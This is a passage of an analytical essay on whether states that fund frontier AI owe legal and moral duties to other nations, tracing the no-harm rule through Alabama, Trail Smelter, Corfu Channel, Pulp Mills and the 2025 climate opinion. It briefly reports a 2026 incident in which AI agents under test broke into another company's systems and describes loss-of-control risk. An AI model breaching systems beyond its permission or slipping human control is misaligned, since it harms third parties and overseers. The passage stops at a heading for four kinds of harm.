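# A state's responsibility to other nations for catastrophic risk from AI it funds

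## What do governments pay for, and what could go wrong abroad?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the work of building them. Private companies do most of that work, but governments pay for part of it by buying the models, funding research, providing computing power, subsidising chip factories and taking shares in the laboratories. Many scientists think this work carries catastrophic risk, meaning a chance of harm as severe as mass death, the collapse of essential systems or even human extinction. Such a catastrophe would also harm people in other countries, who have no vote on the spending. What does a government that pays for frontier AI owe to them and their states?

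No court has answered that question. Any answer has to draw on settled law, on analogies with older cases about smoke, rivers and the climate, and on moral argument, and these do not carry the same authority.

A *funding state* pays for frontier AI in any of the ways just listed. A *host state* has the developer working in its territory or under its jurisdiction. The United States is both for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, which are all American companies that have sold to the Pentagon. Saudi Arabia is only a funding state for xAI, in which a Saudi state-owned company has invested. A host state can pass laws, send inspectors and, as a last resort, close a laboratory. A foreign investor has its shares, any rights attached to them, and the option of not investing again.

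### Five ways of paying

Purchase contracts are the best-documented form of government funding for AI. In June 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office awarded OpenAI a contract worth up to $200 million, and a month later it awarded Anthropic, Google and xAI contracts with the same limit, as Breaking Defense (2025) reported. The office's announcement, which appears in Intelligence Community News' *CDAO partners with frontier AI companies*, gives each award "a $200M ceiling", and Kelly (2025), a vice president at Google's public-sector arm, used the same word for Google's. The Pentagon will spend the full $800 million across the four contracts only if it exercises every option in them.

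The Pentagon was buying prototypes as well as subscriptions. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) draws on more than 400 pages of contract papers that The Intercept obtained through a lawsuit. The companies had agreed to build the prototypes for uses ranging from logistics and intelligence to "warfighting", and all four contracts provided for the company and the military to exchange information. A government that pays for prototypes to meet its own needs is more closely involved in development than an ordinary customer is, though this is still different from paying to train the next model.

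The four contracts had different outcomes in 2026. Anthropic wanted terms that barred the use of its models for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon insisted on "all lawful purposes" (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*), and in March it designated the company a national security supply chain risk. On 1 May it announced agreements to put the technology of seven other companies on its classified networks (The Straits Times, 2026, *Pentagon reaches agreements with 7 leading AI companies*). The seven included OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, which had by then absorbed xAI. The Pentagon's technology chief told Vincent and other reporters that about 90 per cent of the classified work had moved off Anthropic's models by September.

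Anthropic sued twice because the Pentagon had used two different laws, and the results conflict. On 27 August a federal judge in San Francisco found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public statements on AI safety, but she left intact the government's basic right to choose its own supplier (The National Law Review, *Anthropic v. DoW*). On 25 September an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the designation made under the other law. The majority accepted the Pentagon's worry that an overly constrained model might shut down in the middle of a military operation (Defense News, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). It also found it sufficient that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory push updates to it, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (*Supply Chain Risk Designation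 Upheld*, 2026). Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). The request was still pending on 20 November, when *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) argued that the full court would probably grant it.

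The quarrel was about surveillance and weapons. It is not evidence that the Pentagon weakened any protection against catastrophe, but it is relevant to how much influence a buyer has. Anthropic estimates its losses from the designation in the billions of dollars, many times the contract's ceiling, so the size of a contract is a poor measure of how much the customer can harm the company. The case also shows that customer and host state are separate roles, since the United States will still be Anthropic's host state if the Pentagon stops paying it.

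Research grants are usually smaller and go mostly to universities and non-profit institutes. In August 2025 the US National Science Foundation announced $75 million for the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory in Seattle, to build fully open AI models for scientists. The chip designer Nvidia added $77 million. Such models trail the leading companies' products, so such a grant contributes to frontier AI only indirectly, through methods and trained people the companies can later use.

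Governments also support AI research by providing time on public computers. The United Kingdom spent £225 million on Isambard-AI, a supercomputer in Bristol that opened in July 2025, and researchers can apply to use it. Providing computing time gives the state a form of control that cash does not, because the operator decides who can use the machine and what they can run on it.

Subsidies and guarantees tend to support frontier AI indirectly, through chips and electricity. The largest American examples come from the programme for chip factories. In November 2024 the Department of Commerce finalised an award of up to $6.6 billion to TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer of most advanced AI chips, for its plants in Arizona. Chips from those plants may end up in a frontier laboratory or a hospital scanner, which makes it harder to say what the state has paid for. Under a guarantee, the state promises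 to repay a lender if the borrower cannot. This adds a further difficulty, because the promise may cost the treasury nothing and still determine whether someone builds a data centre.

The last form is equity, and the money often crosses a border. HUMAIN, an AI company owned by Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, announced in February 2026 that it had invested $3 billion in xAI. In the same month, Anthropic announced a $30 billion funding round. GIC, which manages Singapore's reserves, was one of the two lead investors, and the Abu Dhabi fund MGX was among the co-leaders. Anthropic did not publish how much each had invested.

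Most of these sums are small compared with private funding. The four Pentagon awards, at their ceilings, total less than 3 per cent of that single Anthropic round. Anthropic said its revenue was running at $14 billion a year at the time, and it has grown since. If the Pentagon had spent the company's full $200 million within a year, that would have been about 1.4 per cent of revenue. Equity is the exception, as HUMAIN's $3 billion was about 15 per cent of the $20 billion that xAI said it raised in the same round, enough to make HUMAIN a significant shareholder. These comparisons cover only American companies. The public share may well be larger in China, where national and local state funds invest in AI firms, but it is harder to calculate.

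### How the harm could reach other countries

The United Nations has had a scientific body for such questions since August 2025, when the General Assembly established a panel of 40 independent experts. In its preliminary report of July 2026 the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) wrote that the gap between fast-improving capabilities and the methods for managing risk "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". Three routes to such an outcome recur in the literature:

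- Biological misuse: an AI model gives someone without specialist training enough help to make and release a dangerous pathogen, and the outbreak travels with the passengers.
- Attacks on infrastructure: a person or an AI agent (a system that plans and acts on its own with the tools it has) uses flaws in widely used software to disable power, hospitals or payments, in many countries at once.
- Loss of control: humans can no longer reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system, and it pursues a goal that is incompatible with their safety.

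Of the three, the evidence is strongest for software. The Panel described a model that found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. It also reported that the best systems' success rate on one test of reproducing known vulnerabilities rose from 22.6 to 83.1 per cent in a year. Bringing down a power grid takes more than finding a flaw, and defenders can use the same models to repair what they find. The Panel wrote more briefly about biology, describing "potential assistance" to private actors.

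The latest assessment of loss of control is a brief the Panel published on 21 September 2026. It covers an incident that summer in which AI agents being tested at OpenAI broke into another company's systems. The Panel announced its findings in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). It found that a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it had all been present in a real system, and that a local failure could spread across national borders. The Panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but it also declined to treat the uncertainty as a sign that the systems will stay controllable.

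That careful position leaves room for disagreement within the Panel. Its co-chair Yoshua Bengio said in July that science cannot currently guarantee that AI will not cause catastrophic harm, as The Straits Times reported in *Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks, UN panel warns*. Another member, Joëlle Barral of Google DeepMind, said in September that stoking fear does little good and that scientists should work out what can and cannot be known, as the Singapore daily Lianhe Zaobao reported in *20多国发联合声明 吁对前沿AI设具约束力安全措施*. The two statements are compatible. Experts disagree widely about how likely a catastrophe is, but none of the three routes depends on the victim's country having built, bought or even permitted the system.

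Most countries have had no part in building advanced AI. According to the Panel, American institutions produced 59 of the notable AI models of 2025, Chinese institutions 35 and the rest of the world 13. The United States had 75 per cent of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters, and China had 15 per cent. Private firms produced 91 per cent of the notable models. 118 countries, most of them in the global South, take no part in the major discussions on AI governance, and most governments lack the staff to assess a frontier model themselves. The Panel also considers the global South more exposed to misuse, because it has fewer means of limiting the damage.

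On 21 September 2026, the leaders of 20 countries and the European Union issued a declaration calling for international oversight of frontier AI. The Straits Times listed the signatories in *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*. The United States and China did not sign, and Lianhe Zaobao noted that the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India did not either. Singapore and the United Arab Emirates signed, and both have sovereign funds invested in Anthropic, so some of the states calling for oversight also help fund frontier AI.

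### Legal and moral responsibility

In international law, a state is responsible when it commits an *internationally wrongful act*. An act or omission must count as the state's own (lawyers call this *attribution*), and it must breach an obligation the state has towards others. If either element is missing, the state is not legally responsible for a disaster caused by a laboratory, however great the harm.

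Moral responsibility does not depend on a treaty or a court. A government that knowingly exposed foreigners to grave danger for its own profit could be acting wrongly even if it had broken no legal rule. A state that files a treaty report a week late has broken a legal rule, but few people would think it had acted immorally. Moral and legal duties also differ in whom they protect. A moral duty can be owed directly to a farmer in Kenya, whereas legal duties of this kind are owed mainly to other states, so the farmer depends on the Kenyan government to raise a claim.

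States make international law mainly through treaties and custom. A treaty is a written agreement that binds only the states that join it. Customary international law requires a general practice among states and their acceptance that the practice is law. The second condition excludes things states do only out of habit or courtesy, such as receiving visiting presidents with a guard of honour. A customary rule binds even states that never signed anything, though many lawyers accept a narrow exception for a state that objected persistently while the rule was forming. Custom is the more important source for frontier AI because no worldwide treaty deals with its catastrophic risks.

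An *advisory opinion* is a court's formal statement of what the law is. The General Assembly, the Security Council and certain other UN bodies can request one from the International Court of Justice, the UN's principal court, but individual states cannot. Unlike a judgment, which binds the parties to a case, an advisory opinion is not binding. But where the judges find that a customary rule exists, the rule itself binds states, and a government that disagrees has to argue that the Court misread the law.

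The signatories of the September declaration wrote that AI must be "developed and used in line with international law". They assumed that existing law already applies to AI, but did not name a specific rule. The declaration is not a treaty or a court's opinion, but if many states repeated such statements and acted on them, lawyers could cite them as evidence of customary international law. That evidence is thin so far, because twenty governments and the European Union have signed, but the two leading host states have not.

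How much a duty demands depends on whether it is one of result or of conduct. A *duty of result* requires the state to bring something about. For example, the Chemical Weapons Convention required states with declared stockpiles to destroy them, and a sincere but incomplete effort would not have been enough. A *duty of conduct* requires the state to try properly. In Bosnia's case against Serbia in 2007, the International Court of Justice held that the duty to prevent genocide is of this kind. A state must use all means reasonably available to it, but it does not break the duty merely because genocide happens anyway.

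A funding state might insist on independent testing, pay for good security and keep the power to halt the work, and someone might still use the model to start an epidemic. Under a duty of result, the epidemic alone would put the state in breach, whereas under a duty of conduct, the countries that suffered would have to show that the funder failed to do something it could reasonably have done. That might be hard to show. The Panel found that government experts mostly see the test results that developers choose to share, and a foreign government would start with even less information.

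## Where does a state's duty not to harm other countries come from?

The main legal basis for such a claim is the *no-harm rule*, the customary duty of a state to prevent activities under its jurisdiction or control from causing significant harm to other states. Harm is significant if it is more than trivial or merely detectable. The duty is one of conduct, which means that a state must make a reasonable effort to prevent the harm, known as *due diligence*, but does not have to succeed. The rule developed through disputes about warships, smoke, sea mines and pulp mills rather than from a single treaty, and some of the early decisions are weaker authority than their fame suggests.

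### Warships from Liverpool

In 1862, while Britain was neutral in the American Civil War, a private shipyard in Liverpool was building a ship for the Confederacy, the breakaway southern states. American diplomats warned the British government who the ship was for, but the order to detain it came too late. The ship sailed to the Azores, took on guns and supplies from two other vessels that had come from Britain, and became the *Alabama*. It captured or destroyed more than 60 American merchant ships before a Union warship sank it in 1864.

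The United States wanted Britain to pay for the losses, and in 1871 the two countries agreed to arbitration. The *Treaty between the United States and Great Britain, 1871 (Washington Treaty)*, as published by Trans-Lex, required a neutral government to use due diligence to stop anyone in its jurisdiction from equipping a ship that the government had reasonable ground to believe would make war on a friendly state, and to stop any such ship from leaving. A neutral government also could not let either side use its ports as a base for naval operations.

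In September 1872, five arbitrators from the United States, Britain, Italy, Switzerland and Brazil gave their award in Geneva. According to the text on Trans-Lex, an online legal library, they held that a neutral government owes diligence "in exact proportion to the risks" that its failure would create for the warring sides. Britain had not acted on the warnings in time, and it had later let the *Alabama* into its colonial ports repeatedly. The arbitrators also refused to accept inadequate legal powers as an excuse. If the same principle applies to AI, a government cannot defend itself by saying it had no law allowing it to inspect laboratories.

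The arbitrators awarded the United States $15.5 million in gold by four votes to one. The British arbitrator, Sir Alexander Cockburn, dissented, but even he conceded that the authorities had not shown due diligence over the *Alabama* itself. Britain paid in September 1873, according to an old history digitised by Project Runeberg.

The arbitrators considered separately for each ship whether Britain had taken enough care. The *Shenandoah* had left London as a merchant vessel, and they found unanimously that Britain was not at fault for its departure. But the ship later recruited men in secret at Melbourne, where the colonial authorities were negligent, and the arbitrators held Britain responsible, by three votes to two, for everything the ship did afterwards. They cleared Britain of responsibility for several other Confederate ships.

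The award has limits as a source of general law. It concerned neutrality in wartime, and Britain declared in the treaty that it did not accept the three rules as the law in force when the claims arose. It agreed only that the arbitrators should judge Britain as if it had undertaken to follow them. In a Commons debate in March 1873, recorded in Hansard, a speaker described the rules as an agreement between two countries that might one day become international law.

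### Smoke in the Columbia valley

The best-known decision on cross-border harm also concerned a private business. The Consolidated Mining and Smelting Company smelted lead and zinc at Trail, in British Columbia, about seven miles from the American border. Sulphur dioxide drifted down the Columbia River valley into Washington State and damaged crops and trees. In the 1920s the company built taller chimneys to disperse the smoke, but this made the damage across the border worse. It also offered to buy affected farms, but Washington did not allow foreigners to own land.

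In 1931 a joint commission of the United States and Canada recommended a payment of $350,000. According to the United Nations summary of the commission's report, the money was to go into a trust fund for people who had suffered damage and would not cover lost taxes or trade. The United States was not satisfied. Under a 1935 convention, Canada agreed to pay the $350,000 for damage before 1932, and a tribunal would decide what Canada owed for later damage and how the smelter should operate.

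The tribunal had an American member, a Canadian member and a Belgian chairman. Its awards of 1938 and 1941 appear in the United Nations' *Trail smelter case* (1941). In 1938 it ordered Canada to pay $78,000, plus interest, for damage between January 1932 and October 1937. It refused to compensate businesses whose customers the smoke had made poorer, because it considered such losses too remote and uncertain to measure. In 1941 it found no further damage and ordered no further payment. Together with an earlier $350,000, the total was $428,000 before interest.

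In the best-known sentence of its 1941 award, the tribunal held that a state may not use its territory, or "permit the use" of it, in a way that causes injury by fumes to another state's territory, or to people and property there. The case must be "of serious consequence", and the claimant must establish the injury by "clear and convincing evidence". The word "permit" extends the rule to private industry. The tribunal held Canada responsible in international law for the conduct of a smelter that the government did not run.

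Both conditions refer to an injury, and a state worried about a future catastrophe has none to show. But the tribunal also discussed a Swiss dispute about danger alone. The canton of Solothurn had sued neighbouring Aargau over a shooting range that endangered Solothurn's territory, and the Swiss Federal Court stopped the shooting. The court later allowed it to resume after planned improvements, although some danger would remain. It thought that Solothurn went too far in demanding that all danger be removed, and that a range near the border needed no more precautions than one in the interior. The tribunal used the case to illustrate how hard it can be to say what counts as an injurious act.

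The tribunal let the smelter keep operating. For almost three years, partly at Canada's expense, scientists studied the valley's air with balloons, aircraft and gas recorders. The tribunal then set an hourly limit on the smelter's sulphur emissions, ranging from zero to 11 tons depending on the season, the time of day, the wind and the turbulence. Rain or snow lowered the limit by two tons. If a recorder between Trail and the border showed too much gas for 40 minutes and the wind was unfavourable, the smelter had to cut its emissions by four tons an hour, or stop them if the turbulence was also bad. Both governments received monthly summaries and could send investigators to inspect the plant. The United States had wanted a fixed payment whenever the readings passed a set level, but the tribunal thought this would hamper the smelter unnecessarily.

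Once the two governments had arranged how to settle such claims, compensation would be due for any future damage, even if the smelter had followed every instruction. This is closer to a duty of result than to due diligence, the more lenient standard that the International Court of Justice later adopted.

### How much does Trail Smelter prove?

Some scholars doubt that such an unusual case can support a general rule, because Canada had accepted liability before the tribunal met. The arbitrators wrote in their 1938 award that Canada "has assumed by the Convention an international responsibility" for the damage, so they did not need to decide whether Canada would have had to pay without that agreement. They also expressly declined to decide whether the smoke had violated American sovereignty.

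The tribunal's legal sources were also mostly American. It knew of no international decision on air or water pollution, so it turned to the US Supreme Court's decisions in disputes between American states. In one, Georgia had sued two companies whose smelters in Tennessee were destroying its forests. The convention required the tribunal to apply American law as well as international law, and the tribunal found the two consistent. But Canada and the United States, unlike Georgia and Tennessee, do not belong to a federation with a supreme court above them.

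The tribunal answered both points. It held that Canada's duty existed "apart from the undertakings in the Convention", and noted that Canada had not questioned the general principle that a state must protect other states from injurious acts by people within its jurisdiction. It cited the *Alabama* award as one of the decisions based on that principle. It also considered it reasonable to follow US Supreme Court decisions where no international rule contradicted them and nothing peculiar to the US Constitution made them unsuitable.

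These arguments are reasonable, but Trail Smelter is not enough on its own to show that states generally accept the no-harm rule. Three arbitrators decided the case, which was a dispute between two friendly neighbours, Canada and the United States. Both had industry near the border, and the tribunal observed that an American company might one day cause damage in Canada. States without that shared interest took no part. The rule's status as customary law therefore depends on what governments and courts did later.

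### From two neighbours to a general rule

In October 1946 two British destroyers struck mines in the Corfu Channel, within Albanian waters, and more than 40 sailors died. Britain took Albania to the International Court of Justice. The Court never established who had laid the mines, but it reasoned in 1949 that Albania watched that coast too closely for anyone to have laid them without its knowledge. Albania should therefore have warned approaching ships, and it had done nothing. The Court relied on every state's obligation not to knowingly allow its territory to be used for acts contrary to the rights of other states.

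This principle is wider than the one in Trail Smelter because it is not limited to fumes or environmental harm. It is also more demanding for the claimant, who has to show that the other state knew. The Court held that control over territory does not prove knowledge. But because that control keeps foreign investigators out, the Court allowed the victim to rely more freely on inferences from circumstantial evidence.

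Governments stated the duty in general terms at the UN's environmental conference in Stockholm in 1972. Principle 21 of the Stockholm Declaration recognises a state's sovereign right to exploit its own resources. It also recognises the state's responsibility to ensure that activities within its jurisdiction or control do not damage the environment of other states or of areas that belong to no state, such as the high seas. The Trail Smelter tribunal had mentioned only a state's own territory, but "jurisdiction or control" can extend beyond it. The declaration was not a treaty, but governments repeated the principle at Rio de Janeiro in 1992.

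The International Court of Justice endorsed the duty not to harm other countries in 1996, in an advisory opinion to the General Assembly on whether international law ever permits the threat or use of nuclear weapons. The Court wrote that states have a general obligation to ensure that activities within their jurisdiction and control respect the environment of other states and of areas beyond national control, and that this obligation is "now part of the corpus of international law relating to the environment". It did not survey what states had done in practice before reaching this conclusion, and it did not find that environmental law prohibited nuclear weapons. Still, the opinion meant that lawyers no longer had to rely on the Trail Smelter arbitration, a dispute over a smelter in British Columbia, to show that the rule existed.

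Meanwhile the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts that drafts and codifies international law, was trying to set out what the duty required. Pemmaraju (2023), the third member to lead this work, recounts its long history in *Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities*. The Commission took up harm from lawful activities in 1978. The first leader, Robert Quentin-Baxter, wanted to balance a state's freedom to act against its duty not to injure others. His outline included duties to inform and cooperate, but neglecting them would not by itself have exposed a state to a legal claim. His successor, Julio Barbosa, dropped this exemption but still thought that an affected state could seek redress only after harm had occurred.

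The members also disagreed about who controls a dangerous activity. In 1984 gas from a chemical plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. An American company, Union Carbide, controlled the plant. Developing countries did not want to answer for risks that foreign companies managed and that they had no means of assessing. In 1989 Barbosa proposed that a state should be accountable only if it knew of the risk or had the means of knowing. He later suggested presuming that a state had this knowledge or means unless there was evidence to the contrary, but this did not satisfy the developing countries.

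In 1992 the International Law Commission separated prevention from compensation, and in 2001 it completed 19 articles on prevention. They cover activities that international law does not prohibit but that carry a risk of causing significant transboundary harm through their physical consequences. The state where the activity takes place must take all appropriate measures to prevent the harm, or at least minimise the risk. It must require prior authorisation for the activity, assess the risk, notify the states likely to be affected and consult them if they ask. These duties apply as soon as there is a risk, even if no harm has occurred. The UN General Assembly took note of the articles but never turned them into a treaty, so they bind states only where they restate customary international law.

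The Court dealt with several of the same duties in *Pulp Mills* in 2010. Uruguay had authorised two large mills on its bank of the River Uruguay, which forms part of the border with Argentina, and a Finnish company built one of them. Argentina complained about pollution and said Uruguay had not given it proper notice. Citing *Corfu Channel*, the Court described prevention as a customary rule that originates in the due diligence a state must exercise in its territory. A state must use "all the means at its disposal" to avoid significant damage to another state's environment, which includes passing suitable laws and enforcing them vigilantly. The Court added that general international law requires an environmental impact assessment where a planned industrial activity may cause significant harm across a border.

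Argentina won only part of the case. Uruguay had broken its treaty duty to inform a joint river commission before it authorised the mills. But Argentina had not proved that the working mill caused harmful pollution, and the mill stayed open. In 2015 the Court similarly found that Costa Rica had wrongly built a road along a border river without first assessing the environmental risk, but that Nicaragua had not proved significant harm. If the rule covers AI at all, countries worried about a foreign AI laboratory might take some encouragement from these rulings, because a government's failure to assess a risk can be proved before any disaster happens.

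### A rule that states often break

The harder objection is that pollution crosses borders every day and governments seldom accept legal responsibility for it. After the 1986 Chernobyl accident spread radioactive fallout over much of Europe, no affected government brought a formal claim against the Soviet Union. Customary law requires a general practice among states, so a sceptic can say that the no-harm rule consists mostly of declarations.

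This argument is as old as the Commission's project. In 1983, in a passage that Pemmaraju quotes, Quentin-Baxter acknowledged that some people saw "no rule" emerging from such diverse practice. He agreed that governments usually negotiate a settlement without settling who had which rights. But he thought the practice consistently showed that a state has to contain a danger that arises on its territory or under its control, and should if possible agree the terms with the countries affected.

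The International Court of Justice answered objections of this kind more generally in Nicaragua's case against the United States in 1986, when it held that a customary rule does not require perfectly consistent conduct. If a state appears to break a rule but defends its conduct by appealing to an exception or justification within the rule, its defence tends to confirm the rule. In the disputes about cross-border harm, the defendants mostly contested the facts instead, but that too suggests that they accepted the rule. Albania denied knowing about the mines, and Uruguay argued that its mill was clean. Neither they nor Canada, in the dispute over fumes reaching Washington State, claimed that states may harm their neighbours as they please.

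This is stronger evidence that states accept the rule than that they obey it. Silence after an accident is also hard to interpret. European governments may have thought they had no claim over Chernobyl, or they may have wanted to avoid setting a precedent because they had nuclear plants of their own.

### The climate opinion of 2025

In 2023 the UN General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice what obligations states have in respect of climate change. According to the Court's advisory opinion of 23 July 2025, the participating states and organisations generally agreed that there is a customary duty to prevent significant harm to the environment. A minority argued that the duty covers only direct harm from one country to another, such as smoke crossing a border, and not climate change, which results from the accumulated emissions of every country.

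The Court unanimously rejected that limit. It relied on its 1996 statement, which had included areas beyond national control, and concluded that the duty also applies to global environmental concerns. The Court also rejected some high-emitting countries' argument that the climate treaties took precedence in defining what states must do, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *International Court of Justice Advisory Opinion on the Obligations of States* (2025). States outside the climate treaties therefore still have duties under customary international law, according to *Climate*, a summary by the UN's information office in Brussels (UNRIC).

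The Court also settled in its opinion that the duty is one of conduct, borrowing the test from its 2007 genocide judgment. It called the standard of care for the climate "stringent" because science has established the risk beyond dispute, and it mentioned fossil fuel subsidies among the conduct that may breach a state's obligations. As the law firm Gilbert + Tobin's *A landmark climate verdict* explains, the Court also held that the duty is an obligation owed to all (*erga omnes*). Any state may invoke a breach of such an obligation, even if it has not been injured itself.

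After the Court's 2025 opinion, it is difficult to argue that the no-harm rule depends on Trail Smelter or applies only between neighbours. A government that denies the rule now has to explain why the Court was wrong in 1996, 2010 and 2025. A government could still dispute almost everything that decides an actual case. The Court did not find any particular state responsible for climate damage, and it acknowledged that doing so may raise complex questions about causation and how to divide responsibility among several states.

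In the contested cases, from the *Alabama* to the pulp mills, the defendant was the state where the danger arose. None concerned a government that had only paid for a dangerous activity in another country. Nearly all the modern legal authority is also about the environment. The Court traced the environmental duty to the broader no-harm principle in Corfu Channel, a case about mines and ships, but it did not say what other kinds of harm that principle covers.

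## Does that duty cover harm caused by AI?

No court or treaty has settled whether the no-harm rule covers AI. According to Maroz (2026), in *Principles of Responsible State Behavior*, the only treaty devoted to AI is the Council of Europe's 2024 convention on human rights, democracy and the rule of law, which is not freely open to every state. She argues that existing international law nevertheless applies to AI systems at every stage, from design to use, and few lawyers would dispute that. But a rule can apply to a new technology without covering every harm it causes, just as a speed limit applies to electric cars but does not cover battery fires.

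The duty may not cover harm caused by AI, for two main reasons. The leading modern cases on the no-harm rule concern the environment, and the International Law Commission's 2001 articles on prevention cover only harm that an activity causes through its "physical consequences".

### Harm to people as well as rivers

The smaller obstacle to applying the duty to AI is that the past cases are environmental. The International Law Commission (2001) defined harm in its articles as harm to "persons, property or the environment", so an epidemic would count even if it did no environmental damage. The Commission also chose not to list the dangerous activities the articles cover, partly because fast-changing technology would soon make any list out of date. It noted that states had already accepted the principle of prevention in treaties on matters such as nuclear accidents and space objects.

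The rule is also older than modern environmental law. Coco and Dias (2024), in *'Handle with Care'*, apply it to AI and trace it to disputes about weapons, hostile propaganda and the treatment of foreigners. They quote Robert Quentin-Baxter, who wrote in 1983 that no one had ever intended to reduce the Commission's project to "questions of an ecological nature".

Since 1996 the International Court of Justice has described the duty in environmental terms, and a government could argue that this excludes harm caused by AI. But the Court was dealing with rivers, the climate and the effects of nuclear weapons, so it did not need to decide whether the duty went further. A government making this argument would have to explain why customary law covers damage to another country's environment but not injury to its people, such as hospital patients.

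### What is a physical consequence?

The limit to physical consequences is more awkward. The Commission chose this wording to keep its subject manageable by excluding harm from a state's monetary, social or economic policies. The articles do not apply, for example, if a central bank raises interest rates and a neighbouring country's currency collapses.

The Commission's commentary takes the limit further than that purpose required. The activity must have a physical quality, and the harm must follow from that quality "in response to a natural law", without an intervening policy decision. The commentary gives the example of a weapons store. A later attack is not a consequence of the storage in this sense, because storing weapons does not mean that anyone will use them in a war. But the articles can cover the store because explosives can go off by accident.

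A frontier AI model is a large file of numbers that runs on computers in a data centre. On a narrow reading of the commentary, the articles would cover a fire at the data centre or pollution from its generators, but not anything the model did over the internet. On a broader reading, they would also cover physical damage in another country that results from running the model, provided no government's policy decision comes in between. The phrase about natural law supports the narrow reading, but the Commission's reason for having a limit supports the broader one, since a model that shuts down a foreign water supply has little in common with a change in interest rates.

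The wording of the articles does not settle the matter, because they are not a treaty and the Commission limited them for convenience. It did not find that customary law had the same limit. Coco and Dias argue that state practice already extends the no-harm rule to some harm that is not physical. Their examples, mostly from United Nations surveys, are revenue lost when a boundary was drawn, anxiety about possible nuclear damage and the cost of relocating people. These are weak evidence for a general rule, partly because anxiety about nuclear damage still arises from a physical danger.

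### The argument about hackers

Governments have long considered a closely related question: whether a state must stop people on its territory from launching cyber operations against other countries. Those who think so usually start from the duty in *Corfu Channel* not to knowingly allow one's territory to be used against other states' rights. The Court did not limit this duty to physical activities. In *Cyberspace, Non-State Actors and the Obligation to Prevent Transboundary Harm*, Buchan considers it well established in customary law that the duty applies to a state's computer networks.

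The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), an influential but unofficial study of how international law applies to cyber operations, also treats the duty as binding. Under Rule 6, a state must exercise due diligence in not allowing its territory, or networks under its control, to be used for cyber operations that affect other states' rights and have "serious adverse consequences" for them. Rule 7 requires the state to take all feasible measures to end such an operation, but the Manual does not extend the duty to general preventive measures. This makes it less useful to a country worried about catastrophic AI risk, because once an operation is under way it may be too late to prevent the harm.

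Governments have collectively been more cautious. In 2015 a group of government experts at the United Nations agreed that states "should not knowingly allow their territory" to be used for internationally wrongful acts involving information technology, and the General Assembly endorsed the group's report. But the group called this a voluntary, non-binding norm. Finland, France and the Netherlands have since described due diligence in this field as an obligation, while Argentina, Israel, New Zealand and the United Kingdom have expressed doubts about a binding rule. European and Chinese views also differ, according to EU Cyber Direct's *Due Diligence*.

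Sceptical scholars argue that state practice this divided cannot support a customary rule. Kenny (2023), in *Cyber Operations and the Status of Due Diligence Obligations in International Law*, adds that due diligence is the standard of care within particular rules, not an independent source of duties, so a lawyer has to identify a rule before asking how much care it requires.

Coco and de Souza Dias, who later wrote about AI, gave the most developed answer two years earlier in *'Cyber Due Diligence'* (2021). They agree that due diligence is a standard of conduct, but think both camps went wrong by searching for one special rule on cyber operations. In their view, all existing international law applies to computer networks unless states have agreed otherwise, so a state already has a "patchwork" of four sets of duties: the *Corfu Channel* duty, the no-harm rule, the duty to protect human rights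 and, in armed conflict, the duties of humanitarian law.

This lets the claimant ask sceptics to show that states have made an exception to the old rules for computers, instead of having to show that states have accepted a new rule. That seems the better approach, since a country doesn't need a separate customary rule on drones to complain that one has crossed its border. But sceptics can still say that when governments call a norm voluntary, they are indicating how far they think the old rules go. Although the patchwork is a strong legal argument, states have not generally accepted it.

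The two general duties in the patchwork would also work differently for AI. Under *Corfu Channel*, the host state must have known, or had reason to know, what was happening. Coco and Dias think this will often be easier to show than it sounds, because AI systems are known to fail in situations they weren't trained for. They argue that if a state lets companies use facial recognition on a foreign ethnic group that the software has not learned to recognise, it should have known that harm might follow. The no-harm rule depends instead on whether a risk existed, which the Commission judges by what a properly informed observer would have seen.

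Coco and Dias also write that a state breaches the no-harm rule only once harm has occurred and the state has failed to pay for it. This is hard to reconcile with the 2015 decision on Costa Rica's border road, in which the Court found a breach of the duty to assess the risk even though nobody had proved significant harm.

*Governing AI Agents Globally*, a Just Security article by staff of the non-profit Partnership on AI, says that international law "arguably" requires care from states that allow AI agents to be developed or deployed on their territory. The duty would cover malfunction as well as misuse, and would extend to harm to foreign companies and individuals. But the article warns that states are usually responsible for foreseeable harm, and an agent's actions may not be foreseeable.

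### From a valley to the whole planet

Neither the *Corfu Channel* duty nor the 2001 articles require a shared border, although the no-harm rule began with neighbours. The articles apply to harm on another state's territory or in other places under its jurisdiction or control. The Institute of International Law (2023), a private association of international lawyers, noted in a working text that they also cover damage to that state's ships and platforms on the high seas. The articles do not cover damage to the high seas themselves, which belong to no state.

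The Stockholm Declaration and the climate opinion fill that gap for the environment. A month after the climate opinion, the Institute of International Law's *Harm Prevention Rules Applicable to the Environment of Areas Beyond National Jurisdiction* (2025) set out a duty to prevent significant harm to the high seas, the deep seabed and the atmosphere outside national airspace. In the Institute's view, states owe this duty to the international community as a whole. Its resolutions are not binding, but courts and governments sometimes consult them.

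The texts give little support for extending the same reasoning to the internet or the world's payment systems, which everyone shares in a looser sense. The Institute defined the environment as natural elements such as water, air, soil, plants and animals, and in 2025 the Court relied on decades of statements about nature. Governments have made no comparable statements about shared digital systems.

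Countries worried about AI may not need this extension, because nearly all power stations, servers and hospital patients are on some state's territory, where the ordinary rule already protects them. The climate opinion also did not confine the duty to direct harm between two countries, so a pandemic or a worldwide software failure could still fall under the rule even if it struck many countries at once.

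### Four kinds of harm

Whether the duty covers a harm depends heavily on how the harm comes about, even if its scale is the same. The four cases below concern the host state, since whether paying for the work creates a duty is a separate question.

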